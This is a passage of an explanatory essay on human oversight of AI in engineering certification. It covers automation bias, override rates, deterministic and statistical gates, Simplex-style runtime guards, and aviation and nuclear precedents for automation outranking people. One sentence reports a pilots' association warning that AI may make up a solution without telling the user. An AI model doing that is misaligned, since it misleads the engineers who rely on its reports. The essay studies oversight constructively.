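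In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with it answered 71.0% correctly when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, since more than half the answers were wrong even without a chatbot and some people would have given the same wrong answer on their own. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% understates its influence, because the 31.5% includes the many questions on which people never opened the chat.

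The experiment used puzzles with no lives at stake, and the chatbot was wrong far more often than any plant would tolerate. Engineers can also check an output against calculations and inspection data. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readily people in general accept a fluent answer than of how often engineers do.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers become worse at finding errors when errors are rare. Inspectors already work under this condition because most of what they inspect has no flaw, as Virkkunen, Haapalainen and colleagues point out in *Effect of Feedback and Variation on Inspection Reliability*. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

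If reviewers of AI outputs behave the same way, a better AI system still leaves fewer errors overall. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers miss 7% of those errors, 35 get through. If only ten are wrong and reviewers miss 30%, three get through. But once the system has improved, the plant should not assume that the engineer still catches 93% of the errors.

The volume of AI-assisted work makes this worse. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, says Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The rule assigns each change to someone qualified to reject it, but it also sends the extra output of many people with AI tools to a few reviewers. Suppose a senior engineer reviews four changes a day from each of six colleagues, and a careful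 review takes 15 minutes, for a total of six hours. If AI doubles the number of changes, she needs twelve hours. Even if she spent a whole eight-hour day on reviews, she would have only ten minutes for each. A company that adopts such a rule has to limit the number of changes, add reviewers or accept shallower reviews.

Time pressure does not seem to make people defer to an AI more often. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per question. Accuracy fell with and without the chatbot, but these participants followed its wrong answers about as often as those with unlimited time (72.3%, against 74.6%).

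A plausible output also anchors the reviewer, who adjusts the AI's version of the problem instead of forming her own. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from an industrial control system. After a change in requirements, one AI agent rewrites the tests and has a second check how the inputs interact. The second reports no failures, but it has covered only single interactions. A third agent detects that an important combination is still untested, but the summary obscures this. An engineer can therefore check every test in the summary and still miss the untested combination. Enoiu has no data yet on how often this happens. Shaw and Nave found that access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of what it told them was wrong.

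People who supervise an AI can gradually lose the skill to judge its work because they get less practice at doing it themselves. *Human machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, a 2025 study of aerospace inspection by Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, covers three levels of automation, the highest of which makes the inspector a supervisor. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the decline. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally to maintain their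 skills, and engineers could likewise do some assessments without the AI system.

Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing and carries a greater risk of sole blame, even when the engineer has spotted the error. She can accept the "fit" verdict and be finished with the file, but if she rejects it, she must write a justification, arrange another inspection and explain the lost production to the manager. If the vessel then turns out to be sound, the mistake is hers alone. If she had agreed and the vessel had failed, she could point to an approved system that made the same mistake.

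The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took a little extra effort. Temperament may matter too. Bertović's trainees who were least inclined to take risks committed more errors of commission than the others (2.4 of a possible four, against 1.7), perhaps because they saw agreement as the safe choice.

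### Can a human reviewer make a bad tool acceptable?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. They assume that officials can spot an algorithm's mistakes, but research suggests that people mostly cannot. Green concludes that the policies do harm by promising a human check, because this makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools and for agencies and vendors to shift responsibility to the official overseeing the algorithm. He would put the burden of proof on agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way before adopting it.

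Green asks for evidence that human review works, and a plant that counts an engineer's signature as a safeguard could reasonably be asked for the same. Engineers are arguably better placed than most of the officials Green had in mind. An official who disagrees with a defendant's risk score has little to check it against, while the vessel's engineer can run a separate calculation or order another scan. Reviewers also catch some errors, as Bertović's trainees did when they raised detection to 94%, and removing them would lose those corrections. Both points are compatible with Green's proposal, which does not call for removing reviewers.

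In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish considers what happens to the reviewer after an accident, comparing the human in an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Straits Times quotes her as saying that the operator "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where much of the blame fell on operators and pilots who had limited control over the automation.

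Engineering licences deliberately concentrate responsibility, however, and the evidence is mixed on whether people who will take the blame look more carefully. In research that Bertović cites, accountability changed how students worked with an automated aid but had no such effect on professional pilots, possibly because the pilots already felt accountable. If engineers resemble pilots, threatening them with more blame would achieve little. Ryan and colleagues more constructively suggest modelling who is responsible for each task during system design and moving a task if its holder can't perform it. They tried the method on the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, involving an autonomous vehicle, and on an AI tool that supports clinical decisions. In the plant, such a model would probably assign responsibility for the batch of a hundred files to whoever set the deadline, as well as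 to the engineer who signed them.

### Judging first, more time and feedback

An engineer can guard against anchoring by recording her own verdict before she sees the AI output. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), a review of AI in testing students, suggests withholding the AI's decision until the end for this reason. Researchers use the same order to measure how advice influences people. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the United States Military Academy and members of the public identified aircraft before and after receiving advice, so researchers can count how often bad advice leads someone to abandon a right answer.

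People who judge a case before the AI advises them may become attached to their first answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to write down a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. So the procedure reduces automation bias partly by increasing algorithm aversion, and a plant that adopts it should send disagreements to a third person who has seen neither verdict. Bertović similarly recommends that human inspectors not know what a previous inspector found. In a 1986 survey she cites, 66% of inspectors thought it unlikely that they would find anything another inspector had missed.

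Engineers also save no time if they assess every vessel before reading the AI output. The plant could reserve this procedure for decisions that are hard to reverse, or apply it to a random sample.

A time budget sets the minimum time each review should take and limits the batch size to fit. A hundred assessments in an eight-hour day allow less than five minutes each, which is hardly enough to open the scan. The case for a budget on the vessels is therefore strong, but it rests more on arithmetic than on trials. Shaw and Nave's participants followed about three-quarters of the wrong answers even with unlimited time, so a budget makes a proper review possible but does not ensure one.

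Their third experiment, with 450 people, tested a stronger remedy. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, versus 20.0% in the comparison group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% versus 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They still accepted most of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and engineers who rate cracks usually don't get immediate feedback.

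### What an override rate can and cannot show

A plant can easily count how often its engineers reject AI outputs, and the count is tempting as a measure of oversight. Enoiu includes human overrides among several possible measures of reliance. The trouble is that the override rate mixes three quantities. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the engineer rejects, and f the share of right outputs that she rejects, the override rate is

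r = e·c + (1 − e)·f.

As an illustration, suppose two engineers each review 1,000 assessments, of which 50 are wrong:

| | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 50) | 45 | 5 |
| Right outputs rejected (of 950) | 5 | 45 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 5 | 45 |

Both engineers have an override rate of 5%, which equals the system's error rate, but the second lets through nine times as many errors. A rate near zero could mean that the AI system is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. A rate of 30% could mean that engineers are catching a bad system's errors or that they distrust a good one. Setting a target would make the rate less reliable, since engineers could reject files just to meet it.

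Changes in the override rate are more useful. If an engineer's rate falls from 5% to 1% in the week her workload doubles, while the AI system and the mix of vessels stay the same, her manager has good reason to look at the files.

The planted errors suggested earlier for the batch of a hundred would measure c directly, and correct outputs with a known answer would measure f. Both samples have to be fairly large. If an engineer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Wolfe's results suggest that planting errors more often would also keep reviewers more alert, because errors would be less rare, though engineers who start looking for planted errors may review differently from usual.

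Tests with planted errors cover only the kinds of error that their writers think of. A quality manager can change a crack depth or swap two scans to see whether the engineer notices. But if only the engineer suspects that frequent starts and stops make a particular steel crack faster, no test file will contain the error of ignoring that effect, and a perfect score on the other errors is little evidence that she would catch it.

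## How can authority be divided between engineer, AI and fixed checks?

Engineers would miss fewer errors if they had fewer files to review. A firm can let fixed checks accept the AI outputs that a computer can measure, and send engineers only the rest. Tan develops this idea into a framework that assigns authority separately for each unit of work instead of once for the whole project. The same project can then include an AI-written program that a fixed check accepts and a decision that no AI system may make.

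The more cautious option is to have a human review every AI contribution. Tan objects that this doesn't by itself record what the reviewer checked or against which specification, and that a repeatable check suits some work better.

### Six arrangements for a unit of work

A unit is a piece of work uniform enough for the same division of authority to suit all of it. "Assess the vessel" is too broad to be one unit. It includes measuring the crack on the scan, calculating its growth and deciding whether to restart the plant, which are separate units because a computer could check some of them and not others.

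The firm chooses an arrangement for each unit by answering questions in a fixed order. If an established tool already does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile, the firm keeps the tool. If AI can't contribute, or the firm isn't allowed to use it, people do the work alone. If AI can help but its output isn't allowed to become the finished product, the firm uses AI only for advice. If the output is allowed to become the finished product, the firm checks it with a deterministic gate, or with a statistical gate if it has no deterministic one. If it has neither, it relies on an engineer's adjudication, which is a recorded decision to accept or reject the output. Only existing gates count, so a firm that plans to write a checker needs an engineer until the checker is ready.

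| Arrangement | What it guarantees | What it does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic gate | Every admitted output meets the approved specification, if the checker is sound | That the specification captures the real requirement, or that the AI system will produce anything admissible |
| Statistically calibrated gate | With stated confidence, errors among admitted outputs stay below a limit and the gate admits at least a stated share | That any particular output is correct |
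| Human judgement with AI advice | An authorised person makes and records the decision, with AI material labelled as advice | That the decision is right, or better than it would have been without AI |
| Human adjudication of an AI draft | No draft takes effect until an authorised person accepts it on record | That the accepted draft is right |
| Retained established tool | The tool produces the result within its validated range, and no AI output replaces it | That the engineer gave the tool a suitable model of the problem |
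| No AI | No AI output contributes to the result | That people do the work well |

Tan does not rank these arrangements, and the table is not ordered from strong to weak. A gate that measures the diameter of a hole gives a nearly certain result about that one dimension. An engineer's adjudication can cover everything that matters about a design, but nobody knows how often it is wrong.

If the plant classed the AI system's "fit" verdict on the cracked vessel as a draft for adjudication, automatic release would break the rules, as would letting the verdict take effect after 48 hours of silence, because nobody would have accepted it. The batch signature is a closer case, since the engineer did record her acceptance of all hundred files. But Tan also requires a recorded reason and the evidence she consulted, which she could not honestly supply for files she had not opened. The framework leaves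 the choice of authorised person to the firm and the law, so the plant manager could still adjudicate if the firm had authorised him.

If the plant used the AI system only for advice, the engineer would write the assessment herself and attach the AI rating to it. Reading a rating could anchor her as much as editing a draft, so she would not necessarily have more control. Tan does not claim that more human involvement leads to better results, but lets a firm also require the engineer to make her own judgment first.

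Even with an established tool, the qualification record would not show that the engineer had put a beam's supports in the wrong place, so Tan treats the suitability of the model as a separate unit for an engineer to judge.

A firm may use AI in a unit only when it has adequate evidence for every condition the arrangement depends on, such as the checker's reliability or the adjudicator's authority. Until then, the unit keeps using its existing process, without AI.

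### Meeting the specification and meeting the requirement

A deterministic gate suits work that is hard to produce but easy to check, such as a program that draws a complicated part. An AI system adds nothing if the check repeats the work, as it does when software compares a stress with a limit.

The gate's guarantee is a logical implication. For an input i and an AI output o,

E(i, o) ⇒ S(i, o),

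where E means that the gate admits the output and S means that the output meets the approved specification. It holds if the checker is sound, meaning that it never admits an output that breaks the specification, and if the input is one the unit was designed for.

This guarantee does not depend on the AI system's reliability. A worse model would have more of its outputs rejected, but the ones that passed would still meet the specification. The guarantee also does not ensure that the gate is useful. A checker that rejected everything would be sound, so the firm needs a fallback, such as another attempt or an engineer doing the work by hand.

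Sometimes a mathematician can prove that a checker is sound. More often, engineers rely on tests and code review, which provide evidence of soundness but not proof.

Even a sound checker tests a design only against its specification, which may not match the requirement. The requirement is what the design has to achieve, usually stated in ordinary language. To write the specification, someone translates part of the requirement into conditions a computer can test, and that translation can be wrong even if an authorised person has approved it.

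*AI as Consumer and Participant* examines a braking requirement taken from the published examples for SysML v2, a language for modelling engineered systems. The vehicle must stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres, and a comment adds that the road condition is poor. The deceleration this demands is

a = v²/(2d) = 27.8²/(2 × 10) ≈ 38.6 m/s²,

or about 3.9 times gravity, which is beyond the grip of tyres on any road surface. The model records no reason for the 10 metres. The poor road appears only as free text with no link to a friction value, so an automatic checker would have nothing to test.

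A gate built on that figure would reject every real car, and somebody would soon ask why. An error in the other direction would be far more dangerous. With a limit of 1,000 metres, the gate would admit a car that slows by only 0.4 m/s², which is hardly braking at all, and there would be no sign that anything was wrong.

Much of the authority in a gated process therefore belongs to whoever approves the specification. The engineer judges the rule once, and it is then applied to thousands of outputs. This is a good use of her time if she reviews the rule carefully, but any mistake she misses will be repeated in every check. For this reason, Tan treats writing the specification as a separate unit, in which AI may draft the text but a person has to accept it. A firm should be wary of using the same model to draft both the specification and the part, since the same misreading of the requirement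 could appear in both.

Gates can also narrow what people look at. When a gate covers the measurable properties and an engineer reviews "the rest", nobody checks a property assigned to neither. Tan requires evidence that the units together cover the whole requirement, but concedes that this evidence also rests on judgement.

### How many cases does a statistical gate need?

For some specifications, checking an output takes an expert or an expensive calculation, so a firm cannot afford to check every one. Tan gives the hypothetical example of AI-drafted summaries of standardised inspection records. Software scores each summary on signals such as missing fields or out-of-range values. Engineers mark a sample of summaries right or wrong, and the firm uses the results to set the score above which the gate admits a summary without review.

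The firm then wants to know how often admitted summaries are wrong. In the simplest case, it fixes the threshold first, takes k admitted cases independently, and finds no errors among them. If the true error rate were α, the chance of seeing no errors in k cases would be (1 − α)^k. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than α, the firm needs that chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − α)^k ≤ 0.05, so k ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α).

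For a limit of 1%, this gives 2.996/0.01005 ≈ 298.1, which rounds up to 299 cases. For 0.1% it gives about 2,994.2, or 2,995 cases. A limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many cases.

These are minimum figures. If the gate admits 60% of summaries, the firm must process about 500 to get 299 admitted ones. If one of the 299 is wrong, the firm needs 473 admitted summaries in total, with no second error, by the same binomial calculation. Choosing the threshold from the same sample also changes the calculation, because the firm would be picking the score that happened to look best.

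The result applies to one version of the AI system and one population of cases. A plant that assesses 150 vessels a year would need two years to collect 299, and the supplier might replace the model before then. The plant could run the new version on stored cases if it has trustworthy verdicts for comparison and the old cases still resemble current ones. The old cases may not resemble the cracked vessel, since the plant now starts and stops more often. Even a valid 1% limit would allow up to one wrong "fit" verdict in a hundred and would give the engineer no assurance about the vessel she is assessing.

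Tan rules out the method for one-off designs because they have no recurring population to sample. The designers of a new bridge can't draw 299 independent examples of it. Sampling from every bridge the firm has designed would give an average over mostly ordinary bridges, and an unusual span could be much riskier. Tan also declines to use subjective probabilities instead. Some engineers may find this too strict, since people do assign personal probabilities to single events, but such a number would be an expert's opinion, and the gate would no longer be based on measurement.

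For recurring work, Tan shows when a gate improves on the process it replaces. Assume that cases the gate rejects go to a fallback that performs as well as the old process did on them. The share of results that meet the real requirement then changes by at least

P(E) × (q − η − γ),

where P(E) is the share of outputs admitted, q is how often the old process would have been wrong on those same cases, η is how often admitted outputs break the specification, and γ is how often they meet it but fail the requirement.

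Suppose a gate admits 60% of summaries, with η at 0.5% and γ at 1%, and engineers used to get 5% of all summaries wrong. The gate probably admits the easy summaries, and engineers may have got only 1% of those wrong. The formula then gives 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 − 1) = −0.3 percentage points, so the firm could end up slightly worse off, even though the gate looks like a clear improvement when compared with the 5% rate. A sound deterministic gate has η = 0, but the firm still has to compare q with γ, which is hard to estimate because it measures what the specification missed.

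### The wing spar that did not pass

The wing spar that Tan analysed was a 2.4-metre aluminium segment of the main beam inside a wing, fixed at one end and loaded at the tip. Of the 17 units, one used a deterministic gate and six used established tools without AI. In four, Tan judged material that AI had produced, and in the other six AI advised and Tan decided. None used a statistical gate, because that requires a population of designs and there was only one.

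Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program that generates the spar's geometry in about 40 seconds, without access to the checker. The gate ran the program and measured the result, including the outlines, areas and positions of holes, to a tolerance of 0.001 millimetres on most lengths. All 23 checks passed on the first attempt, though one success is almost no evidence of how often the model would succeed again. Tan had already tested the gate on 15 deliberately damaged versions of a good program, including one with a hole 1 millimetre out of place, and it rejected them all.

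If the model had failed three times, an engineer would have written the program, which would have had to pass the same fixed check. The check therefore had authority over an engineer's geometry as well as the AI system's.

Conventional software then calculated the stresses on three grids, with 3,218, 12,152 and 47,046 elements. Tan had fixed the test before the run, requiring the stress to be no higher than the allowable value and to change by no more than 5% between the medium and fine grids.

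In the flange (the flat strip along the edge of the beam), the governing stress was 246.5 megapascals against an allowable 469, or about 53% of the limit. But on the medium grid it had been 182.6. The change was

(246.5 − 182.6)/246.5 ≈ 25.9%,

about five times the tolerance. The software returned "not converged", and the question went to engineering judgement.

Nobody knew where the rises in calculated stress would end, so an engineer could not safely dismiss them on the grounds that 246.5 was far below 469 and could rise by another quarter without harm. In some models the calculated stress at a sharp corner keeps growing as the grid gets finer, so the number depends more on the grid than on the metal. Tan did not establish whether that happened here. Buckling passed under the same kind of rule. The spar would buckle at 4.8 times the applied load, the criterion was 1.5, and the figure had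 changed by only about 0.1% between grids.

The failure to converge also exposed a gap in the specification. Tan had expected a misleading stress peak at the clamped end and had excluded that region from the measure. The highest remaining stress was at the opposite end, where the load enters, and the rule did not cover that case. After recording the verdicts, Tan checked the flange away from both ends and found that the stress there had changed by only 0.2%.

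Tan left the rule unchanged rather than exclude the second end too and call the flange a pass. Tan said that a better rule would have to be a new version, set before another run. Redefining the flange measure would not have made the whole stress test pass, because a stiffener had also failed to converge. Its stress still changed by 13% after Tan set aside the elements nearest the flanges.

Neither the AI system nor a favourable number could override the rule fixed in advance. The rule also bound the engineer, Tan, who could not record a pass that the evidence did not support. Tan still decided what to do next, and chose to record the unresolved stresses as a limitation and leave the design unchanged. This division seems sensible for the pressure vessel too. A written rule would define what evidence counts as a pass, and without that evidence the engineer would have to decide what to do next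 and record her name and reasons.

There is little evidence that the division works in practice. Tan ran the workflow once. The same person devised the framework, approved the specification and judged the unresolved results, and no manager was pressing for a release by the end of the day. The study shows that one careful person can follow the procedure, but not whether the rule would have held under the kind of pressure engineers faced the night before the Challenger launch.

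AI also influenced the spar beyond the single gated unit. It supplied the initial geometry values, helped to draft the acceptance criteria, and compiled evidence and proposed findings for several of Tan's judgements. Tan approved or decided each of these, but the drafts could have anchored those decisions. There was also no manual run for comparison, so it is unknown whether the procedure saved time.

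Tan had also audited the record of an earlier run of the same analysis, from April 2026, and none of its 22 items had all the evidence the framework requires. The surviving evidence indicated that some checks recorded as formal or statistical verification were really a person's unrecorded decision. This did not mean that the engineering was wrong. But a firm that believes it already has gates might find that it instead has people accepting results without recording their decisions.

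### Guards around a component nobody fully understands

A gate checks a design before anyone uses it. Bloomfield and Rushby apply a similar idea to the running system. They say engineers should surround a component they can assure only weakly, such as a learned model, with something that compensates, for example a simple and strongly assured guard. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard where a result is hard to construct but simpler to check, which is also where Tan's gate is most useful.

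A guard doesn't need a model of the inner workings of the component it monitors. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that operators can monitor a reactor core through a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity. Engineers define a region in which the plant is safe, and the guard acts when the measurements approach its edge. Other guards can back up the first, so that one failure does not cause an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss adding a second, independently developed component and comparing its results with those of the first. This probably makes the system safer, though engineers find it hard to say by how much.

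The Simplex architecture is the best-known design of this kind. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second when danger approaches. The AI system is the high-performance controller. It flies the aircraft or drives the car, but the monitor can override it at any moment, whatever its output.

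Engineers have begun to adapt this pattern to design work and industrial advice. In *GURU* (2026), AI agents make proposals, validated solvers provide the trusted alternative, and a rules engine selects between them. *ADMITBench* (2026) uses a separate evaluator to test advice from language models in industrial settings. The evaluator reports the first check that a piece of advice failed, which would help an engineer explain a rejection, although *ADMITBench* is a benchmark and not a certified protection system.

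The fallback is easier to arrange in a design office than in an aircraft. A flight controller needs a replacement within a fraction of a second, but a plant can usually leave a doubtful vessel shut down while an engineer works on it. The disadvantage is that a gate normally checks a design only once, while a runtime guard keeps measuring and may catch later what it missed at first.

A guard is also meant to separate the safety argument from the AI model. If the argument depends only on the guard, a firm can replace the model without redoing the argument, which matters when suppliers release new versions every few months. A statistical gate must be recalibrated for each new version. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) reports that nobody had stated precisely when a guard achieves this separation, and that a widely used way of certifying these systems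 violates the necessary conditions. A firm should therefore not assume that adding a guard makes the choice of model irrelevant.

A monitor simple enough to verify easily may have to be cautious, and a cautious monitor will sometimes take control when the AI system was right. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck and proposes letting the monitor and the learned component exchange information while keeping the formal safety guarantees.

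Some tasks have no simple check. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) acknowledge in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that a guard that has to recognise a pedestrian may itself need AI. They want such checkers to differ from the systems they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable. Both conditions are hard to meet if language models tend to make the same mistakes. A second model that reviews an AI-drafted hazard list is therefore a much weaker guard than a program that measures holes.

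The vessel's relief valve is a very good guard against excess pressure. It opens at a set pressure whatever any AI system has calculated. But a growing crack can burst the vessel at its normal working pressure, when the valve would stay closed. A sensor that tracks the crack would help only if someone had first identified crack growth as a hazard and worked out how much was too much. A guard enforces only the limits that people thought to set. If the engineer is right about frequent starts and stops, she has to get their effect into the specification before any gate or guard can act on it.

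## Should a certification rule bar AI from overriding engineers, and how could it be worded?

Until a specification covers the effect of frequent starts and stops, only the engineer's objection keeps the pressure vessel shut. None of the certification texts compared earlier gives that objection priority over an AI output. A new rule could do so. It would bind the company that holds the certificate or approval, so it would also protect engineers who work without a licence under the industrial exemption. But such a rule has to account for engineers who are wrong, and some industries already give automatic systems priority over people for good reasons.

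### Arguments for a bar

Pilots have argued for human authority more insistently than engineers have. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (2025), a joint paper by the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, argues that people who remain accountable for AI-assisted decisions must keep "a commensurate degree of control, understanding and authority", and that a human should always be the final authority. It says AI in the cockpit should present options with a stated level of confidence, never a fixed outcome. It also warns that when liability is unclear, pilots who share decisions with an AI system may choose the action that shifts the blame instead of the best one.

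ECA and IFALPA have pilots, controllers and maintenance staff in mind, but their argument applies at least as well to design engineers. The vessel's engineer signs by name and answers to a board. If a procedure lets the AI's output override her while her name stays on the file, she takes the blame for a decision she opposed.

The best reply to the accountability argument is that the law can move responsibility along with authority. It already does this for air traffic controllers. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, a pilot follows an urgent instruction from the on-board collision-avoidance system even if it conflicts with the controller's. The controller then stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre, and becomes responsible again once the crew report that they are resuming their clearance. A company could similarly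 take over its engineer's responsibility for the AI's output. That would be fair to her, but it wouldn't make the vessel any safer, because the company's liability only starts to matter after the vessel has burst. So accountability justifies a bar only where the engineer is still responsible.

ECA and IFALPA's other main argument is that AI fails outside the conditions its developers built it for. It may stop responding, or make up a solution without telling the user. People can anticipate situations they have never met, as the engineer does when she worries about the plant's new pattern of operation. But the predictions at Ballina show that engineers also perform poorly in unfamiliar conditions, and an AI system may well be better on the familiar cases that make up most of the work. A bar would apply to familiar and unfamiliar cases alike. Its supporters can answer that nobody can reliably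 sort the cases beforehand, so a general rule is a reasonable precaution wherever waiting does little harm.

A clear rule is also harder for a manager to bend. The European Cockpit Association's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* (August 2025) describes the pilot as the "safety conscience" of air transport, whose final authority stops airlines from putting efficiency and cost first. It is easier for a plant manager to dispute whether he gave "due weight" to an engineer's opinion than whether the engineer agreed to the restart.

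Pilots' associations have jobs to protect, so their claims about commercial pressure need support from other sources. They also oppose extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot would be at the controls during the cruise. Juan-Carlos Lozano of the European Cockpit Association calls the push for them "commercially driven" in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The proposal stalled on safety grounds, not because of a rule giving pilots authority. IFALPA told the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation standards, that EASA had concluded in May 2025 that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". A requirement to show equal safety can therefore resist commercial pressure too, and unlike a bar, it allows the change once the evidence shows equal safety. It works less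 well for a single cracked vessel, because nobody will run a two-year study before the restart.

### Arguments against a bar

Suppose the engineer approves the vessel, but the AI system reports a second crack that she overlooked. If an AI output may never override her, her approval stands and the vessel restarts. An absolute bar protects wrong approvals as well as correct objections, which is a strong argument against it. A narrower rule could forbid an AI output from forcing a release but allow it to stop one, which would let AI sometimes override an engineer.

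Engineers can also have authority in name only. Eding Yi points out in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) that a person may be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control the outcome. EASA also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The engineer with a hundred files to sign was in this position. A bar could then do harm if a regulator counted it as a safeguard and relaxed another in return, as Green warned about human oversight of government algorithms.

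Supporters of a bar can answer this objection by adding working conditions to the rule. IFALPA's *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* (2025) suggests a useful one, that taking over from an automatic system should require no "exceptional skill, alertness, or strength" from the pilot. For engineers, the equivalent would be that rejecting an AI output takes no more effort than accepting it. A plant where accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a three-page form would not meet this condition. Without conditions like these, the objection holds, and a regulator would be wrong to count the bar as protection.

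Michael Santoro, a professor of management, criticizes late human intervention more generally in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* His example is an AI system that looks for threats among vehicles. White vans are too common to be suspicious by themselves, so officers rely on cues such as odd driving, location and timing. He argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide people, developers should build them into the model, which can then apply them consistently, and that otherwise the decision falls back on people under pressure, who are biased and inconsistent.

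By the same logic, the plant should build the engineer's suspicion about starts and stops into the crack-rating system instead of relying on her memory. That seems right in the long run. If she rejects the system's verdict on twenty vessels for the same reason, the reason belongs in the specification, where it will still apply when she is away. But she can't write it there yet, because she knows that frequent starts make this steel crack faster but not how many starts matter or how much faster it cracks. Until someone measures that, her objection is the only way to account for frequent starts in the decision. Santoro's complaint about lateness also has less force here, because the engineer objects before the vessel restarts. His opinion article is about policing and emergencies, where an override comes in the middle of events.

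### Cases where automation already outranks people

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and issues commands to climb or descend. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigation agency, a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued commands for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, although the copilot questioned the descent twice. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

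The controller was working two desks alone while a colleague rested, and did not know that his visual conflict alert was off or that TCAS had issued instructions. The crew's decision was not a simple breach of the rules, because their own operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Training guidance from 1997, however, told pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller, as ICAO (2002) reminded its member states two months after the accident. BFU found the international and national rules incomplete and "partially contradictory".

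ICAO then made the ranking explicit in *Operation of ACAS Equipment* (2003), which requires pilots to follow the system's instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. A near-collision over Japan in 2001, which involved the same conflict between controller and system, had also prompted the change. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) gives two reasons for the ranking. The controller may not know the system's instruction, and the systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions, so a pilot who does the opposite may fly into the other aircraft.

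Under this rule, the controller loses authority. The pilot still flies the manoeuvre, may refuse it if it would endanger the aircraft, and keeps "best judgement and full authority" under another clause of the same procedures. In practice, IFALPA, the pilots' federation, wants pilots to use very little discretion. Its *Follow the TCAS RA?* (2021) tells them to follow the instruction even if they believe they can see the other aircraft, since they may be looking at the wrong one. IFALPA also wants a human to have final authority over AI. The two positions are compatible because TCAS is a narrow system with fixed rules, but they show that the federation does not object in principle to automation outranking a person.

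Nuclear reactors go further, since they can shut down without an operator's approval. In the review plan of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the reactor trip system automatically triggers the control rods to keep the fuel within its design limits. This happens even if an operator thinks the reactor could safely keep running. For research reactors and other non-power facilities, NRC staff guidance also accepts a protection system that gives the operator a clear warning instead of acting automatically.

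The reactor trip enforces a limit that engineers calculated years earlier and a regulator reviewed, so strictly it puts the engineers' considered judgement, rather than a machine's, above an operator's quick one. The trip can shut the reactor down but can never force it to keep running.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, by contrast, show the danger of letting software override people. In each crash, the MCAS software relied on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew could not recover. The crashes killed 346 people in total. Boeing kept the software but redesigned it. The new version, which the FAA approved in 2020, compares two sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column.

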